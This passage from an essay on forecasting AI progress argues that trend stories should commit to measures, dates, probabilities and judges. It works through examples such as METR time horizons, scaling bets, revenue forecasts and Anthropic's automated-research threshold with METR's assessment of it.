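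Counting predictions also overstates the evidence when they depend on the same thing. If every pair of errors on n questions has correlation ρ, the questions provide about as much information about a forecaster's average error as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent questions. At a correlation of 0.8, questions on five benchmarks provide only about as much information as 1.2 independent questions. The five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey probably shared a common cause, since models that are good at one tend to be good at the others. AI 2027's list of predictions had the same problem because many of them were about compute.

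A scorecard of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay predicting AGI by 2027, has the same weakness but handles revisions better. Two years after the essay appeared, the scorecard rated three of the essay's predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The three on track were that compute and algorithms would keep improving, that investment would soar and that models would outperform college graduates. We would expect all three if companies keep scaling up AI successfully, so they count as closer to one success than three.

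The scorecard's author runs the website that hosts it, chose its predictions and had a lot of help from Claude in grading them, but also published the evidence that would change each verdict. The prediction marked wrong was that open-source models would fade. In mid-2026 they were about three to six months behind the best proprietary models, and the verdict returns to "open" if the gap exceeds about 18 months for two generations in a row.

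A reader objected that proprietary developers clearly still had an advantage, since investors were putting so much money into them. The author conceded that proprietary models could keep a lasting lead even if open models didn't fade, but stood by the verdict on the narrower claim. They could still disagree about what the essay had meant, but the published threshold gave them a number to check when the next models came out.

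## Commitments that would let each story fail

A published threshold like the one on the *Situational Awareness* scorecard is only one of the commitments that a trend story needs before a result can count against it. Whoever tells the story should write down:

1. the measure, who publishes it, and what will replace it if it saturates or disappears
2. the date on which somebody will read it
3. a probability for each range of results, adding up to 100%
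4. a rival story that gives those ranges clearly different probabilities
5. the auxiliary assumptions, and how to check them before the result is known
6. a judge whom the rival also accepts
7. how far the storyteller's view will move if the result goes the wrong way

The forecast needs a replacement measure because cancelling it whenever a benchmark saturates would discard many of the results that favour optimists. It also needs a rival, since a result that everyone expected can't support one story over another.

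Nobody can list every auxiliary assumption behind a prediction, but people can agree on a deadline for blaming its failure on one of them. A lab that trains a model to test a scaling law can look for bugs and bad data before anyone scores the model. If it finds a fault later, it can repeat the run, but the original score stands until it does.

How much someone should change their view follows from the probabilities. Suppose they are 80% sure of one story, and the actual result had a 10% chance under that story and a 50% chance under its rival. Their odds should fall from 4:1 to 0.8:1, which is a probability of 44%. Writing that number down beforehand would make it embarrassing to stay at 80%.

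The claims below are examples of commitments that would let three popular stories fail. The probabilities are illustrative, and believers in each story would replace them with their own.

### The S-curve story with a year attached

Somebody who expects AI progress to bend in 2027 could say:

> The record 50% time horizon on METR's November 2026 task suite has a 60% chance of growing less than fourfold during 2027, a 25% chance of growing four- to eightfold, and a 15% chance of growing more than eightfold. If it grows less than fourfold, there is a 70% chance that it will grow less than twofold during 2028.

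If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about tenfold in 2027. Someone who believes in that trend might give a 10% chance to growth below fourfold, 25% to growth between fourfold and eightfold, and 65% to growth above eightfold. Growth below fourfold would then favour the S-curve over the trend by six to one, and growth above eightfold would favour the trend by more than four to one.

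The 2028 forecast distinguishes levelling off from a return to slower exponential growth. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would grow 3.3-fold each year, which fits the 2027 forecast but not the 2028 one. A logistic curve can at most double after its inflection point. *METR Time Horizons* predicted only a return to slower growth, in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. People who hold these two views could agree about 2027 and bet against each other on 2028.

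If METR can give only a lower bound, the test uses that bound. If METR retires the suite, the test uses the Epoch Capabilities Index instead, and the threshold becomes a gain of less than ten points rather than growth of less than fourfold. Before 2024, a ten-point gain on the index corresponded roughly to fourfold growth in METR's measure. Progress counts whatever method produced it, so the believer can't exclude progress from a new method by calling it the start of another S-curve.

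People who expect the slowdown later can choose a later year, and those who have no idea when it will come can spread their probability over several decades. A forecast that wide can be a good one, but it gives no reason to expect a slowdown soon.

### The scaling story with one resource

A believer in scaling has to say what developers will scale up. For pre-training, the claim could be:

> By the end of 2027, an open project will train two models with the same recipe, using ten times as much compute for one, and give both the same post-training. The larger model's loss will be within 0.02 of a forecast published before the run (75%). It will also fail at least 25% fewer tasks than the smaller model on an unpublished set (70%).

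The project must be open because the leading companies keep their loss curves secret. A margin of 0.02 is demanding but realistic, since the Delphi team's forecasts missed by 0.018 on average. Ten times as much compute cuts the reducible loss by about a third in the Chinchilla formula, so a quarter fewer failures means abilities improve nearly as fast as the loss. The smaller model should solve between 20% and 80% of the tasks, so that they are neither too easy nor too hard to show a difference.

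Many sceptics accept the loss curve and doubt only that abilities will follow. A sceptic might give the loss forecast the same 75% as the believer but give the task forecast only 25%. Success on the tasks would then favour the believer by 2.8 to 1, while the loss result would favour neither. If the task forecast failed, the believer would have to stop using loss curves to argue about abilities.

Believers who also count reinforcement learning or extra computation while answering as scaling need a separate forecast for each.

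### Two versions of "still early"

Some people who say it is still early mean that AI has plenty of rapid growth ahead. Revenue suits their claim because it has no 100% ceiling. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts the growth of leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and an annualised 8x in 2026 up to the time of writing. An optimist could say:

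> OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, about $100 billion in July 2026, will reach $1 trillion by July 2028 (60%).

That takes growth of 3.2x a year, no faster than the slowest year in Todd's figures. Someone who thinks most willing customers have already signed up might give it a 10% chance.

The optimist should also say whether faster growth in the total would count as acceleration. Todd notes that OpenAI has been growing 3–4x a year and Anthropic 10x, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share rises. For example, if a hypothetical $10 billion company grows 3.5x a year and a $1 billion company grows 10x, their combined growth is 4.1x in the first year and 4.9x in the second, though neither company's growth rate has changed.

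Narayanan and Kapoor wouldn't accept this version, because they expect diffusion to take decades. A claim for people who share their view could compare firms:

> By the end of 2029, software firms that redesigned their work around coding agents in 2026 will produce at least 30% more software per employee than similar firms that bought the same agents and changed little else (60%).

Someone who thinks AI's benefits are small might give this a 15% chance. Chen and Stratton's study of 718 firms suggests economists could make such a comparison. The economists would have to choose the matching firms and the measure of output before seeing the 2029 figures. A miss would undermine the electric-motor explanation for why the gains have been small so far, but it wouldn't show that AI will never transform the economy.

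### An invented comparison after one year

In this invented example, the best AI system has a time horizon of 16 hours, and three people predict the horizon in 12 months. The first expects it to double every four months, which gives 128 hours. The second expects it to double every seven months, which gives 16 × 2^(12/7), or about 52 hours. The third expects a logistic curve with a ceiling of 32 hours that is at its inflection point now. If its initial doubling time was four months, it will reach 32 / (1 + 2⁻³), or about 28 hours.

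A year later, the measured horizon is 100 hours. Suppose measurement errors are lognormal, meaning that they follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If the two predictions are m₁ and m₂ and the measurement is x, the likelihood ratio in favour of m₁ is

exp([(ln x − ln m₂)² − (ln x − ln m₁)²] / 2s²)

where s is the logarithm of the typical error, expressed as a factor. The results for the four-month doubling against its two rivals are:

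| Rival | Typical error: a factor of 2 | Typical error: a factor of 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-month doubling (52 hours) | 1.4 to 1 | About 35 to 1 |
| Logistic curve (28 hours) | 4.9 to 1 | More than 4 million to 1 |

Nobody should take the last figure literally, because real measurements sometimes contain blunders that a bell curve treats as nearly impossible. But the difference between the columns is real. If the three people's views start out equally likely, the less precise measurement leaves them at 53%, 36% and 11%, while the more precise one puts the four-month doubling at 97%.

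A typical error of a factor of 2 is realistic, since METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, corresponds to a factor of about 1.9. About ten independent measurements with a typical error of a factor of 2 would provide as much evidence as one with a typical error of a factor of 1.25. They must be independent because an error that affects every measurement doesn't average out. ErnestScribbler found that uncertainty about how long tasks take people widens the intervals for time horizons by only 14%, so adding more long tasks would probably help more than timing more people.

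Waiting longer would also help distinguish the two exponentials, which give 1,024 and 172 hours after 24 months. Even with a typical error of a factor of 2, a measurement exactly on the faster line would then favour it by 27 to 1, compared with 2.3 to 1 after 12 months. Better measurements or another year of data would do more to settle the argument than further debate about the shape of the curve.

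### A $100 bet about pictures

In June 2022, Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 that AI image generators would soon follow complicated instructions. Alexander expected larger models to fix the problem, while Vitor thought that a real solution would take something close to general AI. They agreed on five prompts, including a pixel-art farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball. The best model available on 1 June 2025 would get ten attempts at each prompt. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one attempt got every detail right. The writer Gwern Branwen would settle any disagreement.

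Three months later, Alexander announced that he had won, based on pictures from Google's Imagen. Imagen wouldn't draw people, so he had used robots instead. Readers objected to this and to several details in the pictures, and he agreed to wait. In 2025 he tried again with ChatGPT's newer image generator, and Branwen ruled that he had won.

Without the fixed prompts and the judge, Alexander would probably have gone on thinking he had won in 2022, and Vitor could have asked for harder pictures in 2025. But the bet didn't show why the pictures had improved. OpenAI had changed the design of its image generator as well as its size, so Vitor could still doubt that scaling up the 2022 design would have been enough.

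We can also infer something about bettors' probabilities from the stakes they accept. At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, bet on whether AI could do at least eight of ten hard tasks by the end of 2027. Brundage will give $20,000 to charity if it can't, and Marcus will give $2,000 if it can. Brundage needs to be more than 91% confident for the bet to be worth making, but Marcus could think AI had an 80% chance of success and still take it. If AI falls short, that will count heavily against Brundage's forecast, but if it succeeds, we will learn little about the accuracy of Marcus's. Some tasks also depend on the judges' taste, since they call for Nobel-calibre discoveries and Pulitzer-calibre books.

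### Anthropic's promise about a doubling

A company can stake its own conduct on a trend. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, has a threshold for automated AI research. The company can reach it by having AI that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or through "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

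- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and at twice the fastest rate it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed significantly to the research.
- Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further.

If the threshold is met, Anthropic must get an outside review of any risk report that has important redactions. If it also has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it must delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It does not promise to delay if competitors are close.

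Doubling the rate of progress means making as much progress in one year as in two at the earlier rate. In the policy's example, compute and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain, so a doubled rate would give an 81-fold gain. If compute still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three years of normal algorithmic progress in one.

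*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much more labour it would take to triple the pace of AI research. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the pace grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows a range of four to nine, then raises the figure to perhaps ten because the easiest ideas are found first. Anthropic's staff said AI was making them about 12 times faster. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this number came from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji, so its closeness to Cotra's figure is weak evidence.

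### Roughly two, with most of the evidence hidden

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to testing the threshold. METR staff spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate wouldn't have surprised them.

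The published evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* how much the estimate changes with the analysis and the choice of models. Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could also show a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no lasting acceleration. Adding unreleased models makes that much less plausible, but dprkay (2026) found in *dprkay's Shortform* that a jump followed by a more modest acceleration fits them quite well.

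| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| A jump with Mythos, then a steeper line | 1.63 after the jump |

The main interval accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score, so it understates the total uncertainty. METR gave two possible reasons for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's older scores might have been too low, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

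Even so, the result was informative, because some people had predicted something else. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR said a figure as low as 1.3 wouldn't have been surprising.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, identifies another view that became less plausible, a strong version of the idea that compute is a bottleneck. It holds that extra research labour hardly helps unless compute for experiments grows faster too. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, and guessed that AI now explained about 80% of it. If that guess is right, the strong version is wrong, though compute could still become a bottleneck later. Davidson adds that people who accept the faster progress but doubt AI's role in it must raise their estimate of something else, such as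 how much progress each unit of research effort produces.

However, outsiders can't check the attribution to AI, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers speed up. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks.

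### Who may declare the threshold met

Cotra concluded in November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had just told prospective investors, in the filing for its stock-market listing, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In August, its public risk report had said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

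These readings differ partly because the policy doesn't specify how sure Anthropic has to be. If 1.3 to 3 were an 80% interval on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true figure exceeded 2 would be about 48%. That would satisfy a rule requiring a 25% chance but not one requiring 90%.

METR's ratio also depends on its baseline, which was the average pace since March 2024, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained pace. If Anthropic had once sustained a pace 20% above that average, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. The policy requires three generations of models for the earlier rate but sets no minimum for the new one, so it's unclear whether a single large jump would count.

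Anthropic decides whether the threshold is met, because it counts as met only "if we determine" that it is. The company has the best information but also a strong interest in the answer. Meeting the threshold could bring delays and outside scrutiny, while fast progress might appeal to investors. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, who interprets the policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said the exact speed-up was hard to determine.

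METR saw much more evidence than other outsiders and took no payment. It had also criticised Anthropic publicly in May, when METR (2026) said the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk. But METR depends on Anthropic for access, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had also received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

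Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence. A reader in that position can judge whether METR's published conclusion fits the policy's wording, but not whether the conclusion is right.

Ideally, Anthropic would write the rule, fixing the index, the baseline and the required confidence in advance, and an outside reviewer with full access would announce whether the threshold had been met. A yes-or-no answer would reveal few commercial secrets. The policy already bars outside reviewers from having a financial interest in Anthropic, but it asks them to comment on risk reports, not to make this decision. The rule should also specify which version of the policy it uses, since the wording changes. An earlier version described the threshold as the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling".

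### Objections to pinning stories down

New theories often fail early tests they should have passed. Copernicus's theory that the Earth moves around the Sun implied that nearby stars should appear to shift over the year. Tycho Brahe looked for the shift in the sixteenth century and couldn't find it. Copernicans replied that the stars were too far away, which looked like an excuse until Friedrich Bessel measured the shift of one star in 1838. If people had been required to abandon a theory after one failed prediction, they would have abandoned this one too soon.

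The commitments above don't require anyone to abandon a theory. A believer whose confidence drops from 80% to 44% can keep working on the idea, and will sometimes be right to. But the objection applies much more strongly to research than to advice. Someone who tells a government that AI will level off before it becomes dangerous, or tells investors that scaling will pay for itself, is asking other people to act on the story now, so they should say what would change their mind, even if the theory is new.

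People can also game precise measures. Developers can train on tasks like those in a benchmark, and a company near a threshold can choose a baseline that keeps it below. Keeping the tasks unpublished makes the first harder, and setting the baseline before the measurement prevents most of the second. A second measure with different weaknesses also helps. For example, a developer that tuned its models to METR's tasks would find it hard to raise software output at hundreds of independent firms that way. Vague claims are even easier to game because the person making them can reinterpret them later.

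The hardest objection is that what people care about may be hard to measure. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's warning that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a program or language model can grade. Good judgement about which experiment to run, for instance, may matter more and be much harder to score. Todd similarly acknowledges that the price of AI can differ from its value, and thinks that competition from open models probably keeps the price lower.

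A poor measure can still provide some evidence if people agree beforehand how much. Suppose there is an 80% chance of a high benchmark score if AI will soon transform research and a 40% chance if it won't. A high score should then double the odds of a transformation, and a low one should divide them by three. Somebody who thinks the benchmark is worthless would give a high score the same chance in both cases, so no score would change their odds. That is reasonable, but then they can't cite a disappointing score as evidence next year.
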